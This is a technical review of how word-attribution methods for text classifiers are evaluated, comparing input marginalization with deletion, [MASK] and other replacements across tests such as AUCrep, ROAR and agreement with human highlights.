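Kim and colleagues trained three classifiers on SST-2 and one on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as MNLI. The SST-2 classifiers were a convolutional network (which detects short patterns of words), a recurrent network and BERT, with test accuracies of 73.0%, 77.5% and 85.8% respectively. The SNLI classifier was a recurrent network with an accuracy of 63.1%. They did not tune the classifiers much because they considered accuracy unimportant for evaluating an explanation method. All four used BERT's tokenizer, so they could process every candidate token from BERT.

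Much of the evidence consists of sentences with words coloured by score. When [PAD] replaced words, punctuation and words such as "to" often had high scores, while IM gave them low ones. In a negative review that found it "a bit disappointing" that a film was merely decent, only IM gave "bit" a negative score for the negative class. Kim and colleagues explain that "bit" softens the criticism compared with other words that could stand there, such as "very". OLM's score for "glum" shows the same effect.

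They also used IM to look for flaws in the classifiers. Both the recurrent network and BERT misclassified "if steven soderbergh's solaris is a failure it is a glorious failure" as negative, and for both, "failure" had a high score for that class. The recurrent network misclassified another positive review, which began "add yet another hat to a talented head", and "add" strongly influenced the result. BERT classified it correctly, with a high score for "good".

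Across 500 SNLI explanations, they found that tokens in the hypothesis, the second sentence of each pair, scored on average twice as high as tokens in the premise, the first. They suggest that the network learned to concentrate on the hypothesis because the same premises recur in the training data with different hypotheses. That is plausible, but a simpler possibility is that the hypotheses in their examples are mostly shorter than the premises, so replacing one word changes a larger part of the sentence.

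These examples show how someone might use IM, but they can only establish that its scores are plausible.

### The AUCrep test

To test faithfulness, Kim and colleagues proposed AUCrep, the area under the curve with replacement. They replaced the tokens of a sentence one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, with tokens drawn from BERT's predictions. After each replacement, they recorded the explained model's probability for the class it originally predicted. If the scores are faithful, this probability should fall quickly and the area under the curve should be small.

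They stop after replacing 20% of the tokens, because BERT learned to fill gaps in mostly intact text and its proposals may get worse when too much is missing. "It's also, clearly, great fun." has ten tokens in BERT's vocabulary, so the test replaces only two. A method that ranks "great" and "fun" highest would do well, while one that ranks a comma first would waste one of its two replacements, because BERT would most likely put the comma back.

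Kim and colleagues report these averages for SST-2, where lower is better. The values for [PAD] and [UNK] come from 700 sentences.

| Method | AUCrep |
|---|---|
| Input marginalization | 0.4972 |
| [UNK] | 0.5170 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5261 |
| [PAD] | 0.5284 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5387 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.5588 |
| LIME | 0.6618 |

DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and gradient SHAP use the model's internals to compare the input with a baseline. LIME hides many random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. The figures for these four methods come from a separate comparison in the appendix, in which IM scored 0.4971.

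IM ranked first, but its lead is hard to interpret. It beat [UNK] by 0.020 and [PAD] by 0.031, but Kim and colleagues give no error bars. They also give no value for replacing tokens in random order, which would show how much of the fall comes from replacing any words at all. The test uses BERT to fill the gaps, as IM does, and Pham and colleagues later argued that this biases it towards IM.

The test also depends only on how a method ranks the tokens. Log-odds and probabilities rank the tokens of a sentence in the same order, so OLM would have the same AUCrep as IM if it used the same average. A good result is therefore evidence for the averaging but not for the choice of log-odds.

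Mehta and colleagues found the description of the measure too brief to follow exactly. According to their written definition, they replaced the top tokens with [PAD] instead of words from BERT. On 700 SST-2 sentences, they obtained 0.4834 for IM, 0.5328 for [UNK] and 0.5608 for [PAD]. If their code matches the definition, this result supports IM, because a test that inserts [PAD] should favour scores computed with [PAD], yet IM still scored better. The evidence is modest because they trained each model only once. They also found a positive sentence in which IM gave the word "great" a negative score.

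### Comparison with sentiment tags

SST-2 sentences come from a larger collection in which people also rated the sentiment of individual words. Kim and colleagues merged these ratings into positive, neutral and negative tags. In a sentence that the model correctly classifies as positive, they expected high scores for positive words, scores near zero for neutral words and negative scores for negative words. They report figures for the positive and neutral words.

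For positive words, they calculated what share were among the ten highest-scored tokens in the sentence. The average over 100 sentences was 0.72 for IM and 0.64 for [PAD]. Pham and colleagues put the average sentence length in this dataset at about 20, and picking ten tokens at random from a sentence of that length would catch half of the positive words on average. In a sentence of ten tokens or fewer, every method gets a perfect result. The chance level for both figures is therefore at least roughly 0.5. The measure also ignores which other words are in the top ten.

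For neutral words, the average score over 500 explanations was 0.053 with IM and 0.175 with [PAD]. Kim and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign of faithfulness, but unlike the other two comparisons, this one depends on the overall size of the scores. Dividing all the [PAD] scores by four would bring the average for neutral words below IM's without changing the words' scores relative to one another.

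Neutral words' scores matter only relative to those of words that carry sentiment. If positive words averaged, say, 0.5 with IM and 1.65 with [PAD], neutral words would score about a tenth as much as positive ones under both methods, and IM would have no advantage. Kim and colleagues don't report the averages for positive words or say whether they averaged signed scores. If they did, positive and negative scores could have cancelled out.

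If these scores are in bits too, the comma's score of 2.5 in the "great fun" example was about 14 times the [PAD] average for neutral words. The example illustrates the effect a preset token can have, but it is probably not typical.

Both comparisons use human ratings, so they measure plausibility and not faithfulness.

### Missing baselines

IM and [PAD] clearly give different explanations, since their scores had a correlation of 0.59 and a rank correlation of 0.54. But the case for IM over simpler methods rests mainly on comparisons with two of them, [PAD] and [UNK], and all the figures for those comparisons are for SST-2. Kim and colleagues didn't test leave-one-out deletion or replacement with [MASK].

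They left out [MASK] because it never appears in the classifiers' training and so would obviously cause the out-of-distribution problem. This is not a good reason, because they included [UNK] precisely to show that the problem arises with any preset token, and [PAD] in the middle of a sentence is also unfamiliar to the classifiers. For the BERT classifier, [MASK] might even have been the strongest of the three, given its role in BERT's pretraining.

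They give no reason for omitting deletion, although they mention elsewhere that removing a token can also produce unfamiliar inputs. Harbecke and Alt had included deletion in their comparisons. The omission matters even for the "great fun" example, because deleting the second comma leaves "It's also, clearly great fun.", an ordinary sentence apart from its slightly odd punctuation. The classifier's output for it might well have been close to 0.979.

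## Comparison with the mask token and other replacements, 2021

In 2021, Hase and colleagues compared marginalization with four simpler ways of removing words, including the two that Kim and colleagues had not tested, deletion and [MASK]. Classifiers were regularly more than 10 percentage points less accurate on text filled in by marginalization than on text altered by the best alternative, and marginalization was over ten times slower. Hase and colleagues recommended [MASK] or attention masking instead, but considered it far more important to train classifiers on texts with missing words.

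### Removing the same words in five ways

They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on 10,000 examples each from SNLI and SST-2. They repeated the training with ten random seeds, which determine details such as some starting weights and the order of the examples. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random from new texts and measured how often the classifiers still gave the correct label. They took a larger loss of accuracy as a sign that a method produces less familiar inputs.

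Deletion, the zero vector and [MASK] change the text or its embeddings, while attention masking changes the model's computation. In each layer, BERT updates every token using weighted averages over the whole text, with weights that add up to 1. Attention masking sets a hidden token's weight to zero and scales up the others so that they add up to 1 again. If four tokens have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, hiding the first changes them to 0, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. Unlike deletion, attention masking leaves the position numbers of the remaining words unchanged.

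For marginalization, BERT base filled the gaps for the BERT classifiers and RoBERTa base filled them for the RoBERTa classifiers.

The good result for [MASK] counts against Kim and colleagues' decision to exclude it as obviously out-of-distribution. A likely reason is that these classifiers started from models that had learned to handle [MASK] in pretraining, where it replaces about 12% of the tokens. Attention masking may have done well for a similar reason, since classifiers normally use it to ignore the padding after short texts. [MASK] might do worse with classifiers that lack this pretraining, such as the recurrent and convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues explained. Even for BERT, a text with half or more of its tokens masked is very different from the pretraining texts.

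### Ten votes against one

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability* compared the methods under unequal conditions, which its supplement describes. For the other four methods, Hase and colleagues chose ten random sets of tokens to remove from each text, ran the classifier on all ten versions and took a majority vote. For marginalization, they used only one set because of the computation required. Marginalization still took close to 48 hours, while each of the others took at most 12, so it took roughly 40 times as long per altered text.

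The vote helps considerably because each version hides different words. With 80% of the tokens removed, a single version shows a fifth of the text, but ten versions together show about 89%. Averaging over several sampled completions cannot make up for this, because every completion starts from the same visible words.

Suppose a single vote between two classes is correct 60% of the time. If the votes were independent, the majority of ten would be correct 73% of the time, counting a tie as half correct. Votes about the same sentence are not independent, so the real gain would be smaller, but voting could still account for a good part of a 10-point gap. This does not affect the ranking of the other four methods.

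### Samples weighted by their own probability

Hase and colleagues did not go through a list of candidates as IM does. They drew 10 random completions of each text from the masked language model. The supplement gives this formula for the classifier's decision:

predicted class = the y with the largest value of ln Σ over sampled v of p(y | v, rest) × p(v | rest)

Here v stands for the words that fill all the gaps, and p(v | rest) is their joint probability given the rest of the text. The logarithm does not affect which class scores highest.

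As printed, the formula counts the probabilities twice. IM weights each candidate on its list by its probability, while OLM samples completions according to their probabilities and weights every draw equally. Sampling this way and also multiplying by the probability gives each completion a weight proportional, on average, to the square of its probability.

The effect is moderate with one gap. In the invented "masterpiece" example, the three candidates had probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the average output was 0.69. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.11, 0.66 and 0.24. The average output then rises to 0.74, and the score for "masterpiece" would fall from 0.30 to 0.25.

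The effect is large when there are many gaps. SNLI examples average about 24 tokens, so removing half of them leaves about 12 gaps. If each word in one completion is twice as probable as its counterpart in another, the first completion has 4,096 times the weight of the second. The most probable of the 10 samples would often determine almost the entire result, even if it contained a misleading word. Marginalization would then have lost most of the benefit of averaging, which would probably have lowered its accuracy.

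This could help explain why Hase and colleagues found, to their surprise, that 10 samples gave slightly better accuracy than 25, 50 or 100 on part of the SNLI validation data. More samples should make a proper average more precise, but would help little if one completion dominated. The difference may also have been chance, and the formula may contain a notation error that is not in the code. In any case, they chose the number of samples by its effect on accuracy, so the tuning itself did not put marginalization at a disadvantage.

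### Accuracy and familiarity

Even a fair version of this test would not directly measure whether inputs are out-of-distribution. If all the words in a film review were replaced with those of another review drawn at random from the same dataset, the new text would be as in-distribution as the original. But if half of all reviews are positive, its label would match the original label only half the time, so accuracy measured against the original label would fall to about 50%.

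Marginalization can cause a milder version of this problem. In one contradictory SNLI pair from Kim and colleagues, an elderly man drinks orange juice at a cafe in the premise and apple juice at a bar in the hypothesis. If "apple" and "bar" are removed, a masked language model that sees both sentences could easily fill in "orange" and "cafe". The sentences would then be identical, and a good classifier would return "entailment". The test would count this correct answer as an error, even though the new pair is fluent. [MASK] would leave both words open and add no evidence for entailment.

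The same thing can happen when only one word changes. In the "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" example, marginalization would look worse than deletion because it inserts words that carry sentiment, such as "wonderful".

If the replacement distribution exactly matched the task's texts and the classifier's probabilities were exact, marginalization would give the true probability of each class given the remaining words, even if some replacements were misleading. No other way of filling the gaps could then be more accurate on average than choosing the most probable class. If marginalization is still less accurate in a fair comparison, at least one of these conditions must fail badly.

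The replacement distribution is the likely cause. The people who wrote SNLI's hypotheses deliberately made about a third of them contradict the premise, and nothing in BERT's training would make it predict contradictions that often. BERT also has little context when 80% of the words are missing. Both problems can make the average misleading even when every completed sentence resembles the classifier's training data.

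Hase and colleagues' results are thus evidence against using marginalization, in this form, to predict labels when many words are missing. They are weaker evidence about its original use, in which IM and OLM usually replace one word in an intact sentence. The masked language model then has much more context, and a wrong word is less likely to reverse the meaning. Replacing 20% of the tokens in a 24-token text already means filling about five gaps.

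### Social misalignment

Hase and colleagues wanted familiar inputs because of what people expect from an explanation. They count at least 15 papers that express unease about out-of-distribution inputs, mostly on intuitive grounds. Their own objection, that scores can depend on the random seed, draws on Jacovi and Goldberg's more specific idea that an explanation is "socially misaligned" when it does not communicate the kind of information people expect from it. People expect attribution scores to show how the model learned to treat words as evidence, not to reflect the seed or the model's prior, which is the set of tendencies that come from its designers' choices rather than the training data.

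Their example of a classifier for single words shows how large the effect could be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models trained with different seeds both give "good" a positive probability of 0.98. Neither saw [MASK] in training, and one happens to return 0.90 for it while the other returns 0.20. Replacing "good" with [MASK] then gives a score of 0.08 for the first model and 0.78 for the second. The word seems hardly to matter in the first model, even though both have learned the same thing about it.

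Two common tests of explanations have the same weakness. Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's confidence falls when the tester removes the words an explanation selects. Sufficiency measures how much it falls when the tester keeps only those words.

In principle, this argument favours marginalization. Every word that BERT predicts is an ordinary input for the single-word classifier, and the average combines outputs that the classifier learned from data. However, the score then depends on BERT's predictions, which people may not expect either.

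The five-way comparison supports the argument only indirectly, because it measures accuracy, not how much the scores for a given text vary between seeds. A classifier could be accurate on texts with missing words even if its exact probabilities, and therefore the scores, varied from seed to seed.

### Training on texts with missing words

The remedy that Hase and colleagues propose is counterfactual training, which makes texts with missing words part of the training data:

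1. Choose a way of removing tokens, such as [MASK] or attention masking.
2. For each training text, make a copy with some tokens removed at random and keep the original label.
3. Train on the originals and the copies in equal parts.
4. Use the same way of removing tokens to compute and test explanations.

Ideally, the copies would lack exactly the words that later explanations remove. But a single explanation can take over 1,000 runs of the model, so random removal serves as an approximation that needs less computation.

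Counterfactual training is meant to estimate the same quantity as marginalization. Suppose many training texts look identical after some of their words are masked, and 60% of them are positive. The classifier minimises its average loss by returning 0.6 for all of them. This is the probability of a positive label given the remaining words, which is the left-hand side of the marginalization identity. The classifier learns it from the task's own texts and labels, so it doesn't need a second model to propose words. In the single-word example, if 60% of the words in the training data were positive, both seeds should learn to return about 0.6 for [MASK], and "good" would score about 0.38 in both.

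This training raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points, more than the typical difference between marginalization and the best alternative. The cost in accuracy on complete texts was small:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.84% | 85.08% |
| BoolQ | 74.16% | 73.76% |
| FEVER | 89.66% | 89.72% |
| Evidence Inference | 58.81% | 57.35% |
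| SST-2 | 92.89% | 92.43% |
| MultiRC | 68.96% | 67.76% |

The average loss is 0.7 points. The confidence intervals overlap on every dataset, but accuracy fell on five of the six.

Counterfactual training also made explanations score worse. On short SST-2 sentences, Hase and colleagues tried every possible selection of words and found a best comprehensiveness score of 56.3 for the ordinary classifier and 49.3 for the one with counterfactual training. On other datasets, scores worsened by up to 24 points. They conclude that ordinary models' scores are inflated, because part of the fall in confidence comes from the unfamiliar input.

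That interpretation is reasonable, but a classifier that often has to manage without some of its words may also learn to spread its reliance over more of the text. Removing a few words would then have less effect, even if strange inputs had never inflated the ordinary classifier's scores. The two models have different weights and may make decisions differently. Hase and colleagues had objected to explaining one model by what another would have done, so their remedy is consistent with that objection only if people also deploy the model with counterfactual training. The remedy cannot repair explanations of a model already in use. They also acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that the training removes all influence of the seed and the prior.

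### Checking whether [MASK] is familiar

Hase and colleagues had trained for a fixed number of missing tokens, but a test that removes words step by step needs a model that can handle any number. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) addressed this with a method called masked fine-tuning. It leaves half the texts in each training batch complete and, in each of the others, replaces a randomly chosen share of the tokens, between 0% and 100%, with [MASK].

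They tested this with RoBERTa on 16 datasets, using five seeds for each. It did not reduce performance on complete texts, but training took about twice as many epochs (passes through the data). Training only on masked texts did reduce performance. On two synthetic reasoning tasks, up to three of the five runs of the larger RoBERTa model failed to converge.

They also ran a simple check that avoids most of the problems with using accuracy to measure familiarity. They replaced every token with [MASK], which leaves only the length of the text. A model that handles missing information sensibly should then do at least as well as always choosing the most common class. RoBERTa with ordinary fine-tuning did worse. For example, if 60% of the texts are positive and a model returns "negative" for every blank text, it is correct only 40% of the time. No filled-in words could have misled the model, so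 the failure must come from how it responds to blank input. RoBERTa with masked fine-tuning did not have this problem.

[MASK] can therefore be one of the best options in a comparison and still be unfamiliar to the classifier. Madsen and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning makes a model forget what it learned about [MASK] in pretraining. They tested this with a statistical check for whether an input produces values inside the network outside the usual range for validation data. Masked texts passed consistently only after masked fine-tuning. The ordinary classifier for BoolQ was an exception, and they suggest that its 7,542 training examples were too few to make it forget [MASK] completely.

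If they are right about BoolQ, the five-way comparison may be affected too. Hase and colleagues trained those classifiers on only 10,000 examples per task, so the classifiers may have retained unusually much of what they learned about [MASK] in pretraining. A classifier trained on all 67,349 examples of SST-2 might make less sensible predictions when [MASK] appears. Training set size is only a rough guide, because forgetting presumably also depends on how many times the training repeats each example.

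Once [MASK] is a familiar input to the model, replacing one token at a time with it is a reasonable way to compute attribution scores. Madsen and colleagues tested such scores by masking the highest-scored tokens first, recomputing the scores after each step, and comparing the loss of performance with the loss from random masking. On SST-2, the average gap was 51.6 points for [MASK] replacement and 31.8 for integrated gradients. When they ignored the sign of the scores, treating words for and against the prediction alike, the gaps were only 16.6 and 13.7, respectively. On bAbI-2, one of the synthetic tasks, the signed versions of the two methods had nearly equal gaps of 40.2 and 40.3.

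These results show that a simple method can work well on a suitably trained model. Madsen and colleagues considered the test invalid for ordinary models and did not run it on them, so the results do not show how much the training improved the scores. The test also uses [MASK] to remove tokens, which favours scores computed with [MASK] in the same way that AUCrep favours IM. None of the nine sets of scores they compared uses replacement words from a language model.

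### Learning absence during pretraining

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* extends masked fine-tuning to pretraining. It presents Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model that generates text by filling in a block of 64 [MASK] tokens over several steps. In pretraining, each block gets a random masking rate between 0% and 100%, so the model learns to work with any amount of missing text, and [MASK] comes to mean "no information at this position".

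Later training can undo this. Instruction tuning teaches a model to answer requests. For LLaDA, an earlier diffusion model, this stage masked only the answers and left the prompts complete, so a prompt with a missing word would have been unusual by the end of training. Steerling-8B's instruction tuning also masks tokens in the prompt to keep such inputs familiar, although the model only has to predict the answer.

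*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines the score of an input token as the fall in the model's raw score for an output token when [MASK] replaces the input token. In practice, it uses integrated gradients, with the embedding of [MASK] as the baseline. The paper describes the path between the two embeddings as a series of states on which the model was trained, but the model was trained only on the two ends. The vector halfway between [MASK] and "masterpiece", for example, belongs to no token. Replacing the token with [MASK] would avoid these vectors but would require one run of the model for each input token.

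The argument for these input scores is based on how the training was designed. The four interpretability measures reported for Steerling-8B all concern a separate part of the model that represents human-readable concepts, and none of them tests whether a token's score predicts the effect of replacing that token with [MASK].

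## Retesting the claim against plain deletion, 2021 and 2022

Pham and colleagues added leave-one-out deletion, the baseline that Kim and colleagues had omitted. They found no evidence that IM is better than deletion, except in the test that Kim and colleagues had designed. The first version of their paper appeared in October 2021 and the final one in November 2022. They did not object to the idea in principle, and describe IM as the closest available estimate of the causal effect of realistically removing a word.

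They trained a separate BERT classifier for each of SST-2, e-SNLI and MultiRC. The e-SNLI dataset is SNLI with explanations and highlighted words added by people. In MultiRC, the classifier reads a paragraph and a question and decides whether a proposed answer is correct.

| Dataset | Average tokens per text | Classifier accuracy | Comparisons of IM with deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 20 | 92.66% | replacing top words, retraining, human highlights |
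| e-SNLI | 24 | 90.92% | replacing top words, human highlights |
| MultiRC | 299 | 69.10% | human highlights |

They also ran a test on SST-2 and e-SNLI that randomizes part of the classifier, which mostly concerns how IM treats predictable words.

The deletion and fixed-token scores are all differences in log-odds, as in IM, so the methods differ only in what fills the gap. Pham and colleagues did not test OLM. However, the replacement and retraining tests use only the ranking of the tokens, so IM's results on those tests would also hold for OLM if it used the same average.

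### Two reproductions

Two groups repeated the AUCrep comparison on SST-2, and IM came first both times. Lower is better:

| Method | Kim and colleagues | Mehta and colleagues | Pham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input marginalization | 0.4972 | 0.4834 | 0.4922 |
| [UNK] | 0.5170 | 0.5328 | 0.5047 |
| [PAD] | 0.5284 | 0.5608 | 0.4970 |
| Deletion | not tested | not tested | 0.5065 |

IM's lead over [PAD] was 0.031 in the original paper, 0.077 for Mehta and colleagues and 0.005 for Pham and colleagues. None of the three groups gives error bars, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

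The tests also differed. Kim and colleagues sampled the replacement words from BERT's predictions, while Pham and colleagues always inserted the most probable word. Pham and colleagues also used only ten candidates per position for their IM scores. When IM used every candidate above the original threshold, it scored 0.4824 and led [PAD] by 0.015.

Mehta and colleagues' result is harder to interpret. The test described in their report inserts [PAD], which should have favoured the [PAD] scores, but those scores came last. One possible reason is that the description doesn't match the code. The choice of classifier may also explain the result, since the report's only curve is for a recurrent network, while Pham and colleagues explained BERT's predictions.

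### How a test can favour one method

Deletion and IM both score a word by removing it and measuring the change in output. AUCrep and similar tests do the same to the highest-scoring words, so a method has an advantage when the test removes words the same way the method does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier gives "What a great film" a positive probability of 0.98, and that removing a word has these effects:

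| Word removed | Probability after deletion | Average probability with BERT's replacements |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| great | 0.85 | 0.55 |

Deletion ranks "a" higher and IM ranks "great" higher. Deleting the top word lowers the probability to 0.60 for deletion's choice and 0.85 for IM's, so deletion scores better. Replacing the top word with words from BERT lowers the probability to 0.97 for deletion's choice and 0.55 for IM's, so IM scores better. Each test only repeats a measurement that the better-scoring method has already made, so neither result shows which word the classifier relies on more.

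In a test that deletes words, no ranking can do better than deletion's on the first removal. IM has a similar guarantee in AUCrep as Kim and colleagues defined it. That test samples a replacement from BERT, so the expected output is exactly the average that IM computes, and IM ranks the word with the lowest average first. Neither guarantee extends past the first removal, because neither method measures the effect of removing several words together. But the first removal matters a lot in short sentences, because both tests stop after 20% of the tokens.

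Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, prove directly from the definitions that deletion gets the best possible result on two existing metrics. One records whether deleting the top-scored word changes the classification. The other is the rank correlation between the scores and the effects of deleting each word on its own. They ask why anyone would use another method if these metrics measured explanation quality.

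The advantage can disappear when a test removes many words. Zhou and Shah also measured comprehensiveness on SST sentences, deleting words in order of importance until none were left. Deletion scored 0.509, where higher is better. Integrated gradients, which deletes nothing, scored slightly higher at 0.525, and LIME scored 0.682. A search for the ordering with the best combined comprehensiveness and sufficiency reached 0.740.

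### The ranking reverses

Pham and colleagues ran the test both ways, once with BERT's words in place of the top-scored ones and once with those words deleted. They then repeated both versions on SST-2 with RoBERTa as the source of replacement words:

| Dataset and language model | What the test does | IM | [PAD] | [UNK] | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT | replaces words | 0.4922 | 0.4970 | 0.5047 | 0.5065 |
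| SST-2, BERT | deletes words | 0.4732 | 0.4374 | 0.4464 | 0.4241 |
| e-SNLI, BERT | replaces words | 0.2816 | 0.3240 | 0.3636 | 0.3328 |
| e-SNLI, BERT | deletes words | 0.3912 | 0.2798 | 0.3742 | 0.2506 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | replaces words | 0.4798 | 0.5037 | 0.5087 | 0.4998 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | deletes words | 0.4981 | 0.4524 | 0.4595 | 0.4416 |

IM is always the best of the four when the test replaces words. When the test deletes words, deletion is always the best and IM the worst. The RoBERTa check presumably changed the classifier as well as the source of the replacements, because deletion's result in the deletion test rose from 0.4241 to 0.4416, although that result involves no replacement words.

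Deletion beats IM in the deletion test by about three times as much as IM beats deletion in the other test. The two tests alter the text differently and their areas are not on a common scale, so the larger margin is not evidence that deletion is better.

[PAD] and [UNK] also beat IM when the test deletes words, although replacing a word with either token is not exactly the same as deleting it. They probably do better because a preset token disturbs a classifier in much the same way as a missing word. Harbecke had found that deletion and [UNK] scores agreed more with each other than either did with OLM.

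Someone who favours IM could fairly criticise the deletion test for relying on unfamiliar inputs, which is why Kim and colleagues created AUCrep. But AUCrep favours IM because both use the same replacements, and it would do so even if every altered sentence were perfectly natural.

Pham and colleagues expect the same bias in other tests that remove words, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Later work on images supports this. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (2024), Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff ranked a set of explanation methods under 40 test setups, which differed in how they filled the removed patches, in patch size and in classifier. The setups produced 17 different rankings when they removed the most important patches first, and 23 when they removed the least important first.

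They also computed Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over many combinations of other features, with several ways of filling the patches. Using the same filling in the explanation and the test almost always gave the best result, but Shapley values beat all the other kinds of method even with the worst mismatch. So the bias can change which method ranks higher when their scores are close, but it doesn't necessarily outweigh a large difference in quality. IM's leads in AUCrep are small enough for the bias to matter.

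Blücher and colleagues suggest running each test in both directions and subtracting the area for removing the most important features first from the area for removing the least important first. This reduced the number of rankings to seven. Pham and colleagues ran only the test that removes the most important words first. For language models that generate text, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that common tests may still penalise some methods unfairly because the altered inputs keep different amounts of information. It proposes correcting for the expected loss.

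### Removing words and retraining

Pham and colleagues needed a test that favours neither method, and turned to ROAR (remove and retrain), the approach behind Hooker and colleagues' experiment with missing pixels. The procedure for text is:

1. Score every token in the training set and in a separate set of texts for evaluation.
2. Delete the 10%, 20% or 30% of tokens with the highest scores in each text.
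3. Train five new classifiers on the altered training set.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered evaluation texts.

Lower accuracy is better because it means the scores identified words the classifiers need. A variant, ROAR-BERT, replaces the top-scored tokens with words from BERT instead of deleting them. Pham and colleagues stopped at 30% because people had marked only about 37% of the tokens in SST as important, and some texts have only four tokens.

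They ran both versions on SST-2, where classifiers trained on the unaltered texts had an average accuracy of 92.62%. The table gives the average accuracy and standard deviation of the five classifiers, in percent:

| Test and share of tokens | Deletion | IM | Random tokens | p-value, deletion against IM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR, 10% | 74.59 ± 0.78 | 76.22 ± 1.18 | 89.22 ± 0.53 | 0.037 |
| ROAR, 20% | 68.94 ± 1.46 | 70.07 ± 0.69 | 87.75 ± 0.19 | 0.174 |
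| ROAR, 30% | 67.89 ± 0.79 | 66.54 ± 1.89 | 85.62 ± 0.53 | 0.197 |
| ROAR-BERT, 10% | 76.79 ± 0.56 | 77.36 ± 0.90 | 89.38 ± 0.47 | 0.267 |
| ROAR-BERT, 20% | 71.95 ± 0.75 | 71.56 ± 1.55 | 88.23 ± 0.31 | 0.631 |
| ROAR-BERT, 30% | 67.62 ± 1.16 | 67.68 ± 0.96 | 85.21 ± 0.47 | 0.925 |

Both methods are far better than choosing tokens at random. Deletion has the lower accuracy in four of the six comparisons and IM in two. Only one difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, and it favours deletion. With 10% of the tokens removed, accuracy is 74.59% for deletion and 76.22% for IM.

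Even that difference may be due to chance. If the methods did not differ, six independent comparisons would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 26% of the time. The other five results do not prove that the methods are equally good. With five classifiers each and a standard deviation of about one point, a difference must reach roughly 1.5 points to be significant, so a small advantage for either method could go unnoticed, though a large one is unlikely.

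The ROAR-BERT results are more informative. ROAR-BERT and IM both use words predicted by BERT, so if retraining leaves some of the matching bias in place, ROAR-BERT should favour IM, but IM still had no clear lead.

In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) describe ROAR's limits, one of which is redundancy in the text. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", hiding "great" leaves enough information to recognise the sentiment. A faithful method could therefore look poor because the retrained classifier learns to use a word that the original ignored. They address this with Recursive ROAR, which recomputes the scores with the retrained model after each round of removals. They also replace tokens with [MASK] instead of deleting them, because deletion changes the length of the text, which can carry information.

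Another problem is that the removals can reveal the label. Suppose a method scores words by their support for the correct label, and "bad" gets a high score in negative reviews. The test then removes "bad" from the negative reviews but leaves it in positive ones, such as "not bad at all". A new classifier can learn that "bad" indicates a positive review, and its accuracy may rise. According to Madsen and colleagues, this can make scores look less faithful than they are, but not more faithful. Accuracy fell at every step in the comparison of IM with deletion, so the results show no obvious sign of this problem, though a weaker form could still have affected them.

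Retraining also means ROAR tests how well a method works for a type of model on a task, rather than whether it correctly explains a particular classifier. The results can vary widely between models. Madsen and colleagues report faithfulness on a scale where 0% matches random removal and 100% is the best possible result. On SNLI, integrated gradients scored 56.7% for RoBERTa and −13.9% for a recurrent network.

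Pham and colleagues used ROAR only with BERT classifiers on SST-2. IM might do better for the recurrent and convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues also explained. Those networks were not pretrained on large amounts of varied text, so a missing word may affect them more.

### Agreement with human highlights

Pham and colleagues also compared the scores with words that people had marked as important. They set negative scores to zero, because people had marked only words that support the label. They then highlighted every token that scored above a threshold, choosing the best threshold for each method from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05.

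One example is a positive review that calls Mr. Tsai "a very original artist in his medium". The reported figures fit a case where people marked four words, deletion highlighted those four and one other, and IM highlighted three words, including one of the four. Precision, the share of highlighted words that people had marked, is 4/5 for deletion and 1/3 for IM. Recall, the share of marked words that the method highlighted, is 4/4 and 1/4. Overlap, the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either, is 4/5 and 1/6.

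The averages are much closer than in this example. F1 combines precision and recall, and higher is better for all four measures. In each cell, IM comes before deletion:

| Dataset | Overlap | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.238 / 0.276 | 0.513 / 0.476 | 0.525 / 0.608 | 0.519 / 0.534 |
| e-SNLI, marked by at least two people | 0.332 / 0.342 | 0.460 / 0.487 | 0.609 / 0.616 | 0.524 / 0.544 |
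| e-SNLI, marked by three people | 0.281 / 0.341 | 0.381 / 0.469 | 0.570 / 0.588 | 0.457 / 0.521 |
| MultiRC | 0.044 / 0.089 | 0.178 / 0.194 | 0.063 / 0.288 | 0.093 / 0.232 |

Deletion is ahead everywhere except in precision on SST, probably because IM highlighted only 30% of the tokens there, compared with 40% for deletion and 37% for people. A method that highlights only its most confident choices tends to have higher precision and lower recall. Pham and colleagues describe deletion's agreement with people as significantly better, but they give no error bars for these figures, and some of the differences are small.

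The largest gap is on MultiRC, where deletion's recall is more than four times IM's. This is weak evidence against IM because people marked whole sentences in MultiRC, so every "the" and every comma in an important sentence counts as an important token. A method that gives such tokens low scores will have low recall, even if it describes the classifier correctly.

The thresholds may also have put IM at a disadvantage. On SST and MultiRC, the best threshold for both methods was 0.05, the lowest available. A lower threshold might have helped IM more than deletion, because IM's scores on MultiRC had an average size of 0.02, compared with 0.09 for deletion.

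All of these figures measure plausibility, because the people who marked the words knew nothing about the classifier. Pham and colleagues argue that a classifier that predicts human labels well should rely on the words people consider important. But a classifier can get the right answer in other ways. When Madsen and colleagues trained RoBERTa on SNLI with one of the two sentences completely masked, it reached 71% accuracy, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. People compare the two sentences to decide how they are related, so if a classifier largely ignores one of them, a faithful explanation of it would agree poorly with the human highlights.

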